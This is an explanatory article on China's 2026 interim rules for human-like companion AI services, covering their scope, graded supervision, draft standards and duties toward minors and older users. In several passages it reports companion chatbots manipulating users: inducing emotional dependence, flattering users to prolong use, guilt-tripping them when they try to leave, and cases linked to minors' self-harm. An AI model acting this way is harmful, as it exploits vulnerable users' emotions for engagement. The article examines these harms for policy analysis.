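# China's 2026 rules on human-like AI: graded supervision and the promotion of companionship for older people

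## What did China issue in April 2026, and which AI services does it cover?

The Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services (the Measures) are China's national rules for AI services that imitate a person and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. "Human-like AI service" is a plainer equivalent of the official term, "anthropomorphic AI interaction service". Five central government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Measures on 10 April 2026. They took effect on 15 July 2026.

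The Measures both restrict and promote these services. Providers may not induce emotional dependence, and their duties include safety reports and break reminders. The state also encourages them to expand into fields such as companionship for older people. Regulators are to supervise the industry in an "inclusive and prudent" and "classified and graded" way. Both are stock phrases in Chinese policy. The first means roughly that the industry gets room to grow, and the second that duties match the risk.

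### Why companion chatbots count as a separate product

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI program with a lasting character, such as a friend, a lover, a grandson or a figure from a novel. It remembers earlier conversations and answers in the same voice each day. People use it for company, rather than to get something done as they would with an ordinary chatbot. One Chinese example is Maoxiang, owned by ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* describes it as an app built around chatting with such characters.

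Chinese commentators justify separate rules by arguing that the danger lies in the relationship more than in any one message. Chen Zihan's essay *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026), published in the newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报), traces three stages of Chinese regulation, which first covered data, algorithms and networks, then content, and now relationships between people and machines. Content rules suit distinct items, such as a fake video that a censor can label or delete. But every message in a companion chat might pass inspection while months of them add up to emotional manipulation, so Chen argues that regulators have to address the design of the interaction and the goals of the service.

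崔 (2026), in *热点回应丨AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线*, reports that Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, thinks an AI's memory and character can produce a continuing emotional exchange in which users easily feel that a real person is answering. The business model also encourages this kind of exchange. Two legal scholars at Xiamen University, 董 and 汪 (2026), point out in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that providers of AI companions profit from long and frequent conversations, and so have a reason to tune their systems to agree with the user.

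Two reported cases of self-harm by minors preceded the rules. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after a long period of immersive conversations with a character on the American platform Character.AI. In June 2025 Chinese media reported that a companion app called Zhumengdao had induced a ten-year-old girl to cut her wrist. 董 and 汪 cite both cases. When the CAC announced the Measures, an official named possible harm to minors among the reasons, along with online information security, health and safety, and deeper ethical problems (Jiang, 2026, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*). The announcement also described older people as users who need protection, and services for them as a growing field of application.

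### From draft to order

The CAC alone published the draft on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026 (国家互联网信息办公室 [CAC], 2025). Five bodies issued the final version as Order No. 21 on 10 April, which gave providers about three months to prepare before it took effect on 15 July.

Apart from the CAC, the signatories are:

- the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy;
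- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which handles industrial policy and telecommunications;
- the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police;
- the State Administration for Market Regulation, which deals with competition, consumer protection and product quality.

The Measures do little to divide the work among the departments. Under Article 4, the CAC coordinates and every other department supervises within its existing remit, according to シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's full Japanese translation. Article 29 names the CAC, the planning commission, the industry ministry and the police among the departments that may summon a provider's head for a formal talk. Article 30, which covers the penalties that the Measures themselves create, names the CAC, the industry ministry and the police. Both lists are open-ended, but neither names the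 market regulator, and Article 30 does not name the planning commission.

That fits the commission's usual work. It and the industry ministry promote industry as well as supervise it. In May 2026 both joined the CAC, the internet regulator, in issuing a policy document on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), which Sinocism's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) translates. The document's title includes both "standardized application" and "innovative development", which suggests that all three agencies have a role in both regulating and promoting AI.

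The planning commission, which signed the Measures, had also signed the 2023 rules on generative AI, along with the ministries of education and science. It is more curious that the Ministry of Civil Affairs did not sign the Measures, since it publishes the national report on ageing jointly with the national office on ageing, and companionship for older people is one of the uses the Measures encourage.

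### The legal rank of an "interim measure"

China has no general statute on AI. 贾 and 龙 (2026) observed in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, a commentary on the draft, that regulators therefore had to rely on other laws. The final text is based on the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and a regulation on protecting minors online, among others.

The Measures are departmental rules, the law professor Zhang Li says in an interview in 法治日报's *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法》施行 “机械陪伴者”如何通过伦理安全关* (2026). Ministries and similar bodies issue such rules, which rank below laws passed by the National People's Congress and its standing committee and administrative regulations issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. Departmental rules bind companies, but no legislature votes on them. The order that opens 国家互联网信息办公室's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the generative AI rules,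 shows the usual procedure. The CAC approved the text at an executive meeting, six other bodies agreed to it, and the heads of all seven signed.

"Interim" indicates that regulators expect to revise the rules, not that the rules will lapse. Article 32 sets a starting date but no end date, and the generative AI rules, also "interim", are still in force after three years. *今起施行，拟人不替代人！创意海报带你读懂AI拟人化新规* (张 and 蔡, 2026) describes this way of legislating with a current Chinese phrase, "small, fast, nimble".

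The flexibility of these rules comes with light penalties. If an existing law or administrative regulation already covers a violation, the authorities apply it. Otherwise they can warn the provider, order corrections, suspend the service and impose a fine. The maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000), and it applies only where the violation has endangered life or health and done actual harm. For a company with millions of users, suspension is surely a bigger threat than the fine.

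The Measures also sit on top of three earlier sets of rules, and a provider has to obey all that apply, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) stresses:

- The algorithm rules, in force since March 2022, apply to services that use algorithms to select or push information, such as news feeds, short-video recommendations and search rankings. Providers whose algorithms can sway public opinion must register them with the CAC.
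- The deep synthesis rules, in force since January 2023, apply to synthetic text, voices, music, images and virtual people. 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, give AI dubbing and virtual idols as examples.
- The generative AI rules, in force since August 2023, apply to any service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China.

An app that recommends characters to its users, gives them artificial voices and writes their lines with a language model could easily fall under all three sets of rules. The Measures would then add a fourth set, covering the user's relationship with the character.

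### What Article 2 covers

Article 2 applies to anyone who uses AI to offer the public in mainland China a continuing emotional interaction service that simulates a natural person's personality traits, ways of thinking and communication style. It covers these services in any medium, including text, pictures, sound and video, and gives emotional care, companionship and support as examples.

张 (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, breaks the definition into three required elements: imitation of a person, continuity, and emotional interaction. A navigation app with a celebrity's voice imitates a person but offers no emotional interaction. A chatbot that consoles a user once and keeps no record of the conversation for the next visit lacks continuity.

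The article then excludes customer service, question-and-answer tools, work assistants, learning and education, and scientific research, but only where the service involves no continuing emotional interaction. A product's label therefore doesn't determine whether the Measures cover it. A language tutor that drills verbs is outside the Measures, but it may well be covered if it also has a name and a temperament, asks every evening how the pupil's day went, and remembers the answer.

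This makes general-purpose chatbots hard to classify. 张 describes a "functional drift" in which people turn to tools such as ChatGPT for comfort, although nobody sold them as companions. 张 reads the rules as covering services whose core aim is to build and maintain an emotional relationship, which would exclude most general assistants. That reading is sensible, but Article 2 does not mention aims or core functions. 董 and 汪 want the regulators to add such language, limiting the Measures to services whose main function or feature is to build, maintain or strengthen an emotional relationship. The amendment would be unnecessary if the present wording already set that limit. Read literally, the article might cover a general assistant because of how people come to use it, whatever its designers intended.

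The word "emotional" is also hard to define. 董 and 汪 complain that the concept is highly abstract, and suggest that regulators look for four signs: the exchange runs over many rounds with the same user, the system adapts to that user's history, its replies go beyond the task into comfort or companionship, and the relationship itself is the main point. A service need not show all four. They borrow partly from American state law. New York's statute on AI companions, as they summarise it, depends on personalised memory, emotional engagement that the system initiates, and sustained conversation. An inspector can test for those features, but "continuing emotional interaction" is harder to test, and much of the judgment falls to the providers, according to Just Security.

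Lawyers also disagree about foreign companies. Latham & Watkins thinks the Measures probably do not cover providers abroad, because the generative AI rules expressly mention such providers and the Measures do not. 贾 and 龙 read the draft as covering services offered from outside China to people inside it, and the final text keeps the phrase they relied on, which refers to the public within China's territory. The Measures probably do not cover a company's purely internal use, because the company is not offering anything to the public.

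### How the draft differed

The draft was broader. It applied to any product or service that simulated human personality, thinking and communication and interacted emotionally with people. It did not require the interaction to be continuous and listed no exclusions, so it arguably covered a bank's customer-service avatar that sympathized with a client over a lost card.

Between January and April, the regulators added the word "continuing" and the conditional exclusions. Both changes favour industry and concentrate supervision on the products that caused the worry. The regulators did not define emotional interaction beyond the examples of care, companionship and support, although 贾 and 龙 had said in January that the term might need clarifying.

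The draft defined a provider as an organisation or individual that uses AI to provide human-like services. The final version dropped this definition, which made the rules less clear. As 董 and 汪 point out, neither version settles whether a company that only supplies the underlying model to a companion app counts as a provider, and the duties on training data could be read to include such a company.

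### The older population

The interest in older users reflects China's ageing population. At the end of 2025, 323.38 million people in China were aged 60 or over, or 23.0% of a population of 1,404.89 million, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China*. Of these, 223.65 million were 65 or over. The government's annual report on ageing, 民政部、全国老龄办's *2025年度国家老龄事业发展公报*, gives the same totals, but it isn't really independent confirmation because the data in its charts come from the Bureau. The Bureau's separate sample survey for 2025 gave a slightly lower share, 22.86%, according to Wang's *National statistics bureau releases population survey results* (2026). The older population has grown by more than 100 million in a decade, according to Caixin's *China’s Elderly Population Tops 323 Million as Aging Pressures Mount* (2026).

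Commentators often add that more than half of these people are "empty-nesters", who live without children at home, either alone or with a spouse. That share has weaker support here than the headcount, because it comes from Just Security and the official totals above are by age, so they can't be used to check it. It is also a poor measure of loneliness, since it includes healthy couples whose children live nearby.

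Older people are not the main market so far either. Just Security cites a forecast, reported by China Youth Daily, that China's AI companion market will be worth more than 120 billion yuan (about US$17.7 billion) by 2027, with users aged 18 to 24 making up about 65% of it.

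## What does "inclusive and prudent, classified and graded" supervision mean?

In Article 3 of the Measures, "inclusive and prudent" refers to how soon and how strictly regulators intervene in a new industry, while "classified and graded" refers to which products they treat more strictly. A government could adopt either approach without the other. For example, it could treat every companion app leniently, or impose strict rules for each risk level as soon as the first app appeared.

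### Room to grow, above a floor

"Inclusive and prudent" (包容审慎) comes from the regulation of internet businesses. In the 2010s, ride-hailing, shared bicycles and mobile payment spread through Chinese cities faster than officials wrote rules for them. The government adopted the phrase as its principle for regulating emerging industries in its March 2017 work report, and Li Keqiang, then premier, explained it in 2018. "Inclusive" meant tolerating new kinds of business that were still largely unknown, provided they met minimum safety standards. "Prudent" meant both that regulators should observe a business they do not yet understand before controlling it tightly, and that they should severely punish fraud, counterfeiting and threats to life in new and old industries alike.

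So "prudent" does not simply mean "careful about risk", as an English reader would probably assume. Half of it is care about regulating.

In 2019 the State Council put the principle into its guidance on the platform economy, and then into a binding regulation on the business environment. Under Article 55 of that regulation, authorities must leave new industries enough room to develop while ensuring quality and safety. They may not simply ban these industries or leave them unsupervised. They must also write rules to suit each type of business, which is already close to "classified" supervision.

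This approach is usually justified by the difficulty of timing regulation. In *迈向敏捷治理，构建基础教育人工智能应用分类分级治理体系*, an article on AI in schools, 郭 and 冯 (2026) cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change before its harms are known and hard to change afterwards. They argue that rules that come too early or are too strict may kill the innovation, while rules that come late cost more and work less well.

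The observation period can end abruptly, though. In April 2021, after several years of official inclusiveness toward platforms, the State Administration for Market Regulation fined the e-commerce company Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market dominance. The same regulator is now one of the five signatories of the Measures.

### The 2023 precedent

Article 3 of the July 2023 generative AI rules provides for "inclusive, prudent and classified and graded supervision", according to Digital Watch's English translation, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Neither "inclusive and prudent" nor "classified and graded" was in the draft that the CAC published in April 2023.

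The regulators also softened many other parts of the rules between April and July. According to PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), they added articles that encourage independent innovation, international exchange and the use of generative AI across many fields. They also removed fines and the power to end a service from the article on penalties. Where no existing law covered a violation, the authorities would first seek correction and order a suspension only if the company refused or the case was serious. The final 2023 text also exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

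As in 2023, the scope of the Measures narrowed between draft and final text. The CAC's draft of December 2025 provided for warnings, public criticism, correction orders and suspension, but no fines of its own. The final text added modest fines, the opposite of the change in 2023. The phrase "inclusive and prudent" appears unchanged in both versions, so it is a poor guide to how strict the rest of a text will be.

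### From "loss of control" to "good"

The regulators rewrote the words around the two phrases. In the draft, Article 3 opened with the principle of combining healthy development with governance by law and ended with "preventing abuse and loss of control" (防止滥用失控). The final article opens by giving equal weight to development and security and promoting innovation alongside governance by law, which is nearly the same formula as in the 2023 rules. The regulators replaced the ending on abuse with a statement that the state is to encourage the services to aim high and seek the good, as シティユーワ法律事務所 translates it.

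This probably doesn't matter much in law, because Article 3 gives providers no duties and Article 8 of the final text still forbids emotional manipulation and inducing dependence. But officials turn to statements of purpose when other articles are unclear, and the key concept of the Measures, "continuing emotional interaction", is very unclear. An official deciding a borderline case now starts from a purpose that is friendlier to the product.

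The worry about losing control still appears elsewhere in Chinese AI policy, including in the principles of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, writes much of the technical detail behind CAC rules and prepared this framework under the CAC's guidance. The first of the framework's five principles is to be inclusive and prudent while ensuring safety, and the last is to ensure trustworthy use and prevent loss of control. The draft of Article 3 had combined the same two ideas.

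### Grading without grades

"Classified" (分类) means sorted by type, and "graded" (分级) means sorted by level. Chinese technology law used both terms before applying them to chatbots. The Data Security Law of 2021 set up classified and graded protection for data. The algorithm rules of 2022 applied the idea to companies that run recommendation systems, and Article 23 lists the factors to consider: the power to sway opinion or mobilise people, the type of content, the number of users, the importance of the data, and how far the algorithm intervenes in users' behaviour. China then promoted the idea internationally in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which 郭 and 冯 quote. The initiative calls for a system to test and assess risk levels, with "classified and graded management".

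The Measures contain no numbered risk levels or table of grades, so a provider cannot look up its app's risk level in them.

The Measures impose duties that vary with circumstances, rather than giving each service an overall grade. Some duties depend on the user's age, and others on events such as a launch or reaching a user threshold. Article 9 requires a provider's content-management technology and staff to suit the type and scale of the service and the characteristics of its users. Under Article 31, a service that touches on health or finance must also meet the rules of those sectors.

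Several Chinese regulators issued separate rules on AI ethics reviews on 20 March 2026, and these come closer to a graded system. Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up an ethics committee and carry out reviews. Certain high-risk activities that affect human behaviour, emotions or health must also go through an expert review, Latham & Watkins reports. Some companion apps might well fall into this high-risk group, since they are designed to affect emotions.

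### The draft standard on classification and grading

TC260 is working out actual levels in a draft national standard on classifying and grading the security of AI applications of every kind. Its secretariat published the draft on 15 July 2026, the day the Measures took effect. According to China Briefing, a business publication of the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, the draft sets out a method for developers and operators to apply to their own products.

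The developer begins with classification, which identifies the kinds of risk a product carries by looking at three things:

- the scenario in which people use it, such as finance, healthcare, education or public services;
- the task it performs, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously;
- how capable and autonomous the system is.

The developer then estimates the probability and severity of each risk and assigns it one of five levels: low, general, relatively serious, major or extraordinarily major. The overall level is the highest one assigned, so a single serious risk can decide the grade of an otherwise harmless product. An appendix lists risks in five areas: cyber systems, information, the physical world, cognition and derivative risks, and ethics. Emotional dependence seems to belong under cognition or ethics, which a conventional cybersecurity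 standard would leave out.

The standard is still a draft, and its timetable is unclear. China Briefing gives 13 September 2027 as the deadline for comments and remarks that 14 months is unusually long. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method*, lists the draft as in consultation and gives the same date. The year may be a mistake, because 13 September 2026 is exactly 60 days after publication, a much more ordinary period for comments.

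Even a finished standard would not complete the system. Standards of this type are generally recommended, not mandatory, although regulators often use them as a benchmark and state-owned buyers may require them in tenders. The Measures also attach no duties to grades, so a companion app graded "major" would currently have the same duties under them as one graded "low". China Briefing expects that future rules might require heavier filing, assessment or licensing at the upper levels. The CAC can already do something similar under Article 22, which allows it to add circumstances in which a provider must assess its service.

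The AI Safety Governance Framework is broader and looser than the standard. It catalogues risks and countermeasures, and TC260 has revised it every year since 2024. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, point out that version 2.0, published in September 2025, already named "addiction and dependence on anthropomorphic interaction AI products" as a risk. They see the draft of the Measures, which followed three months later, as acting on that concern. Version 3.0, published in September 2026, sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise in its use, and those that spread from it into society. An appendix sets out principles for grading them. The introduction describes promoting innovation as the first priority, and preventing risk as the starting point and the goal.

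TC260 also published ethics and safety guidelines in May 2026, which the World Internet Conference (2026), an international body based in China, describes as a "principle-based and reference technical document". In July the committee called for participants to draft security documents for particular sectors. China Briefing mentions only finance, healthcare and broadcasting, not companionship or elder care.

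The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has a different scale. *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度* (宋, 2026) reports that the ministry approved an industry standard in July 2026, which took effect on 1 November, with four levels of risk: severe, high, medium and low. The reported examples concern damage to organisations. A small financial loss or slight damage to an organisation's reputation is low risk, while a shutdown of key business or a leak of critical data is severe. This scale suits a bank, but it is much less helpful for judging harm to a person, such as a widower who has stopped answering his telephone because he prefers his chatbot.

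### In or out

Before a companion service can be assigned to one of these levels, someone has to decide whether the Measures apply to it at all. This decision matters more than any later grade, because a product outside the Measures has no duty under them to remind users to take a break or to watch for signs of dependence, however large it becomes.

Singer and Sheehan, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, noted that the draft rules could have covered nearly all public chatbots, since most sound human and respond emotionally when prompted. They doubted that the CAC wanted this. The draft required companies to get each user's separate consent before training models on that user's conversations, and applying this to all chatbots would have hurt China's AI industry. Singer and Sheehan suggested that regulators might target a type of behaviour,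 wherever it occurs, instead of a category of product.

Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and member of TC260, proposed a way to do that. As Singer and Sheehan summarise it, Hong's test has three criteria:

- **Recognition:** the system can recognise emotions, and this capability is active.
- **Effect:** what it recognises changes what it produces.
- **Style:** it shows a "structured empathetic style", meaning that empathy is built into how it talks and is not an occasional kind word.

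A dialogue that meets any two of the three counts as emotional interaction.

The test's great merit is that engineers can check most of it, but its criteria are not independent. A system must recognise emotions before it can act on them, so any system that meets the effect criterion also meets the recognition criterion. A system that meets the style criterion without recognising emotions meets only one criterion, which is not enough. In practice, then, recognition is necessary. A virtual grandson who speaks tenderly from a script, whatever the user's mood, would fall outside the test, though a lonely person might become just as attached to him.

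The test can also be too broad. A telephone helpline that detects anger in a caller's voice and shortens its answers meets two of the three criteria, though nobody would call it a companion. The final Measures exclude this case with the word "continuing", but Hong wrote the criteria for the draft and they do not measure continuity. A regulator using them today would have to add something, and the four signs that 董 and 汪 propose would work fairly well. 董 and 汪 also want regulators to combine a general definition with a list of examples, so that providers can recognise obvious cases without a test.

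### The standard that has not arrived

Such a test would naturally belong in a technical standard. By February 2026, TC260 had called for submissions for one to accompany the Measures, and recent practice suggested it would come fairly soon. TC260 supplied testing procedures for the generative AI rules several months after the rules themselves. The regulation on labelling AI-generated content and its national standard took effect on the same day, 1 September 2025.

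This time the regulation came before its supporting standards. When the Measures took effect in July, Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, still listed those standards among the next steps (新华网, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, 2026). In late November, Ma Yufei, a researcher at Renmin University of China, wrote in 法治日报 that only one mandatory national standard, on labelling, bears on human-like AI services. Other standards separately cover emotion-sensing technology, data security and recommendation algorithms, but none brings these together for companion services. Ma does not mention TC260's project, so work on it may well be continuing. But more than four months after the Measures took effect, providers apparently still had no official test for emotional interaction.

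Part of the delay may be that excessive catering to users, which Article 8 forbids, is hard to measure. Ma considers several measures a standard could use: hours of use, rounds of conversation per day, the share of emotional words, or the proportion of use at night. Each is only an indirect sign. A person who talks to a chatbot for three hours a night may be dependent on it, or may be a night nurse with long breaks. Standards writers therefore tend to fall back on procedures, such as reminders and limits on night-time use, which are easy to verify but may not stop the excessive catering.

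Ma proposes a true grading system for these products. It would rate each service on the strength of its assigned personality, how strongly it caters to emotions, how far its design aims to keep users coming back, and how continuous the interaction is. Services with higher ratings would have heavier duties on labelling, time management, the protection of minors and ways to leave the service. This would suit companion services better than a general scale because it grades the relationship between user and service, but it would require a way to measure how strongly a service caters to emotions.

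### A worked example: the speaker in the kitchen

Suppose a 78-year-old woman lives alone and has a smart speaker in her kitchen that plays opera, reads the news and reminds her to take her blood-pressure pills. Do the Measures apply to the speaker, and how dangerous is it?

Under Hong's test, the answer depends on how the maker built the speaker. If it only announces the pills in a flat voice, it meets no criterion. If it calls her "auntie" and is always warm but takes no account of her mood, it meets only the criterion of style, so the conversation doesn't count as emotional interaction. If it judges her mood from her voice and suggests ringing her daughter when she sounds low, it meets the criteria of recognition and effect, and the conversation counts even if the speaker's manner is brisk.

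Real products will be harder to classify. Many chatbots run on a general language model with no separate part for detecting emotions. If the woman says that she lay awake thinking of her husband, the model will probably answer gently, because it learned from text in which people answer such remarks gently. If asked whether emotion recognition is "active", the maker could truthfully say that it never installed any. An inspector would do better to test the speaker's behaviour by making the same request in cheerful and in miserable words and comparing the answers.

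Article 2 requires continuity but does not settle whether this depends on the software's memory or the user's habit. For example, a smart speaker might erase its memory every night, though its user has talked to the same voice every morning for a year. Coverage also depends on whether an inspector looks at the whole speaker or only at its chat function, since its news and opera functions would fall outside the Measures on their own.

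The draft standard uses different information. The scenario is a private home, and perhaps also healthcare because of the pills. The main task is generating content, but it becomes decision support if the speaker advises her on doses, and autonomous control if it can switch off the stove. The maker would then assess the five areas of risk. The entries and levels below are invented for illustration, and another assessor could defend different ones.

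| Area of risk | What might happen | Probability | Severity | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber systems | An intruder takes control of the speaker | Low | Moderate | General |
| Information | Recordings of private conversations leak | Low | Moderate | General |
| Physical world | The speaker recommends a dangerous dose | Low | Possibly fatal | Major |
| Cognition and derivative risks | She gives up seeing her neighbours | Unknown | Moderate to serious | General or relatively serious |
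| Ethics | She comes to believe that a person is listening | Moderate | Moderate | General |

Since the strictest result applies to the whole speaker, its advice on medicine doses makes it "major". Her attachment to it doesn't affect the grade. If the maker removed the dose advice and kept only the reminders, dependence would become the deciding risk, and nobody has measured its probability for this product. Assessors would therefore choose "relatively serious" or "general" depending on how cautious they were.

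In this case, the manufacturer assesses its own product and has an interest in the grade. China Briefing advises companies to learn the grading logic early and design their products around a target level. This is sensible commercial advice and could make products safer. But the manufacturer could lower this speaker's grade from "major" by removing the advice on doses, without making the companion any less absorbing.

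## How do a provider's duties grow with its users, its size and the danger?

A provider's duties under the Measures depend on the user's age and state, the number of users, and the provider's record, whatever grade its product receives under the draft standard. The relevant rules span about twenty articles in シティユーワ法律事務所's translation.

### Duties toward every user

Article 8 lists what no provider may do, whatever its size. Much of it repeats older content rules, such as those against inciting subversion and spreading pornography or rumours. It also bars providers from generating content that encourages self-harm, verbally abuses the user or coaxes private information out of people.

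Two of the bans target AI companions in particular. A provider may not harm users' real relationships by catering to them excessively and inducing emotional dependence or addiction. It also may not use emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. Lawyers at the firm Han Kun give improper sales pitches and investment advice as examples of such manipulation (段, 王, 洪 and colleagues, 2026, *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*).

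It is unclear whether a regulator enforcing the ban on inducing dependence would have to prove excessive catering, dependence and damage to relationships, or only one of them. Latham & Watkins joins the three with "and", while Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) uses "or". The difference matters most for people who have few relationships left to damage, such as a widow whose friends have died. If the regulator must prove all three, an app could make her dependent without breaking this rule.

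Article 10 partly fills that gap. Providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. They must also be able to warn of excessive dependence, guide users on emotional boundaries and protect their mental health. A prohibited goal is hard to prove because few companies write it down, though an internal target for daily minutes of use might serve as evidence.

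Article 18 requires providers to label AI-generated content and make clear to users that they are talking to AI. After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must also remind them of the time with a message or pop-up. This reminder applies to all users, although Latham & Watkins lists it among the measures for those who show signs of dependence. California requires a break reminder every three hours, and only for users whom the operator knows to be minors, according to Just Security.

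The reminder is easy to build and inspect, but a heavy user may never see it. Someone who talks to a companion for 110 minutes after each of three meals uses it for five and a half hours a day, but never for two hours continuously. Article 18 does not specify how long a break must be to reset the two-hour count.

Providers must also make it easy to leave. When a user asks to stop, by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, Article 19 requires the provider to end the service promptly and not to hold the user back by continuing the conversation. The rule addresses a known tactic of discouraging users from leaving. In Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), Xin Yanyan, a researcher at a Fudan University centre on AI governance, cites foreign research in which chatbots made users feel guilty when they tried to leave.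 Cui Jingzi, writing in 法治日报 in November 2026, would also give users separate controls over the functions that most affect how strong their bond with the AI becomes.

Article 16 requires providers to secure users' conversations, let users copy and delete them, and keep them from third parties unless the law provides otherwise or the rights holder clearly agrees. To train a model on conversations that contain sensitive personal information, a provider generally needs the user's separate consent. 段 and colleagues expect this requirement to end the common practice of using such data until the user objects.

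Limiting the draft's consent rule to sensitive information was a concession to developers. Under Chinese privacy law, sensitive information includes health, financial accounts, religious belief and biometric data. That clearly covers a man's remark about his heart pills, but it may not cover his remark that he misses his wife, which is probably more useful to a company that builds AI companions.

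The remaining general duties are more routine. Article 11 requires lawful, clean and secure training data, Article 20 requires notice before a service closes, and Article 21 requires a working complaints system with deadlines for replies. Article 12 requires the provider to ask users for their age and for a guardian or emergency contact. *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (钟, 2026) found that some apps, including EVE and MoMood, now require adults to enter an identity number and an emergency contact's phone number.

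### Minors and children under 14

Article 14 also bans providers from offering users under 18 virtual relatives, virtual partners or other virtual intimate relationships, even with a parent's consent.

The provider must also build a mode for minors, with time limits and periodic reminders of reality. Guardians must be able to receive safety alerts, see an overview of the child's use, block particular characters and limit spending. For children under 14, the provider needs a parent's or guardian's consent before offering any other human-like AI service. Article 17 requires the same consent before the provider processes the child's personal information. It also requires compliance audits of how the provider handles all minors' data.

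So a 13-year-old may talk to a friendly virtual physics teacher if a parent agrees, and a 15-year-old may do so without a parent's consent, but neither may have a virtual grandmother.

All this requires the provider to know who is a minor. It must take effective steps to identify minors while protecting their privacy, and it must provide a channel for appeals. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, thinks a provider must check again after registration if a user's behaviour suggests they are not the adult they claimed to be (宋 and 温, 2026, *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”*). To do this, the provider would have to monitor adults' behaviour too.

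Article 15 requires guidance, risk warnings and prompt help for older users. 董 and 汪 object that the Measures sort people only by age, into minors, adults and older people. A 40-year-old with an intellectual disability or a serious mental illness falls into the ordinary adult group. Under China's Civil Code, by contrast, legal capacity depends on mental condition as well as age, and the EU's AI Act also covers vulnerability due to disability or social and economic circumstances.

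The proposed remedy comes from finance, where a firm must check that a risky product suits the client. Before a user opened a highly immersive function, such as a custom-made AI lover, the provider would assess their risk from a questionnaire, their behaviour and any medical documents they chose to supply. It would repeat the assessment if their behaviour changed markedly. People at high risk with nobody to look after them might lose access to the most immersive functions, while those at moderate risk might get time limits. Users could appeal to a human reviewer.

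The gap is real, but the remedy would have providers collect something close to psychiatric information. 董 and 汪 recognize the danger and would forbid commercial use of the results. A company that profits from long conversations would still learn which of its users are the most fragile.

### Size and change

Article 22 names five situations in which a provider must carry out a security assessment and report to the provincial office of the CAC:

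- The provider launches a human-like AI service or adds related functions.
- New technology or a new application changes the service significantly.
- The service has at least 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.
- There are security risks that may affect national security, the public interest or similar matters.
- Another circumstance applies that the CAC and other departments have specified.

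Provincial and national offices of the CAC can also order an assessment.

A service needs an assessment when it launches, even if it comes from a small company and has only fifty users, and another when it reaches either user threshold. Repeating the assessment makes some sense. Before launch, a provider can describe its safeguards but knows little about how people will use the product. Once 100,000 people use it every month, there are records of their hours and complaints.

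The rules grade providers by size in only one step, at 100,000 monthly users. A companion service as large as the general assistant Doubao, which had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026 according to Just Security, would face no further threshold. Crossing the threshold does not in itself bring stricter limits or require extra staff, although Article 9 requires every provider's content controls to suit its scale.

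In practice, a small app that keeps adding functions could owe more assessments than a large one that stays the same. Companion apps change often, and Article 22 leaves unclear whether a new character or voice counts as a "related function". If every small addition counted, provincial offices would receive many reports, so providers will presumably group their updates. The article also sets no deadline for submitting the report after a service passes a threshold.

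### What the assessment covers

Article 23 tells providers to concentrate on eight matters:

- the safeguards they have built;
- how they handle training data;
- how they identify users in extreme situations, respond and intervene;
- the number of users, their hours of use and their ages;
- protection for minors, older people and other groups;
- how they deal with appeals, complaints and reports;
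- whether they have corrected major risks that they or the authorities found earlier;
- other matters that call for assessment.

Emotional dependence is not listed as a separate item. Just Security points out that it is covered only indirectly, perhaps through the figures on hours of use or the general review of safeguards. The omission is odd because dependence is a main reason for having separate rules. A provider could report that its average user spends 70 minutes a day with a virtual friend without having to judge whether that is too much.

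A careful assessor could still include dependence, because the safeguards under review should include the warnings that Article 10 requires. But checking those safeguards would show only whether the warnings exist, and an app with excellent warnings can still have thousands of dependent users. Zhang Li, the law professor whom 法治日报 interviewed about companion robots, wants companies to assess and restrict any design that might cause dependence or heavy spending. Companies would then consider these risks while they can still change the design.

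### When a user is in trouble

The Measures do take account of a user's mental state once it shows. Articles 13 and 18 set out responses that become stronger as the danger grows:

| What the provider notices | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | Make clear that the user is talking to AI, and give a reminder after every two hours of continuous use |
| Signs of excessive dependence or addiction | Remind the user prominently, for example in a pop-up, that AI generates the replies |
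| Extreme emotion | Generate calming replies and encourage the user to seek help |
| A major financial loss, imminent or already suffered | Intervene with help, and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact |
| Clear signs of suicide, self-harm or another extreme threat to life or health | Intervene with help, and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact |

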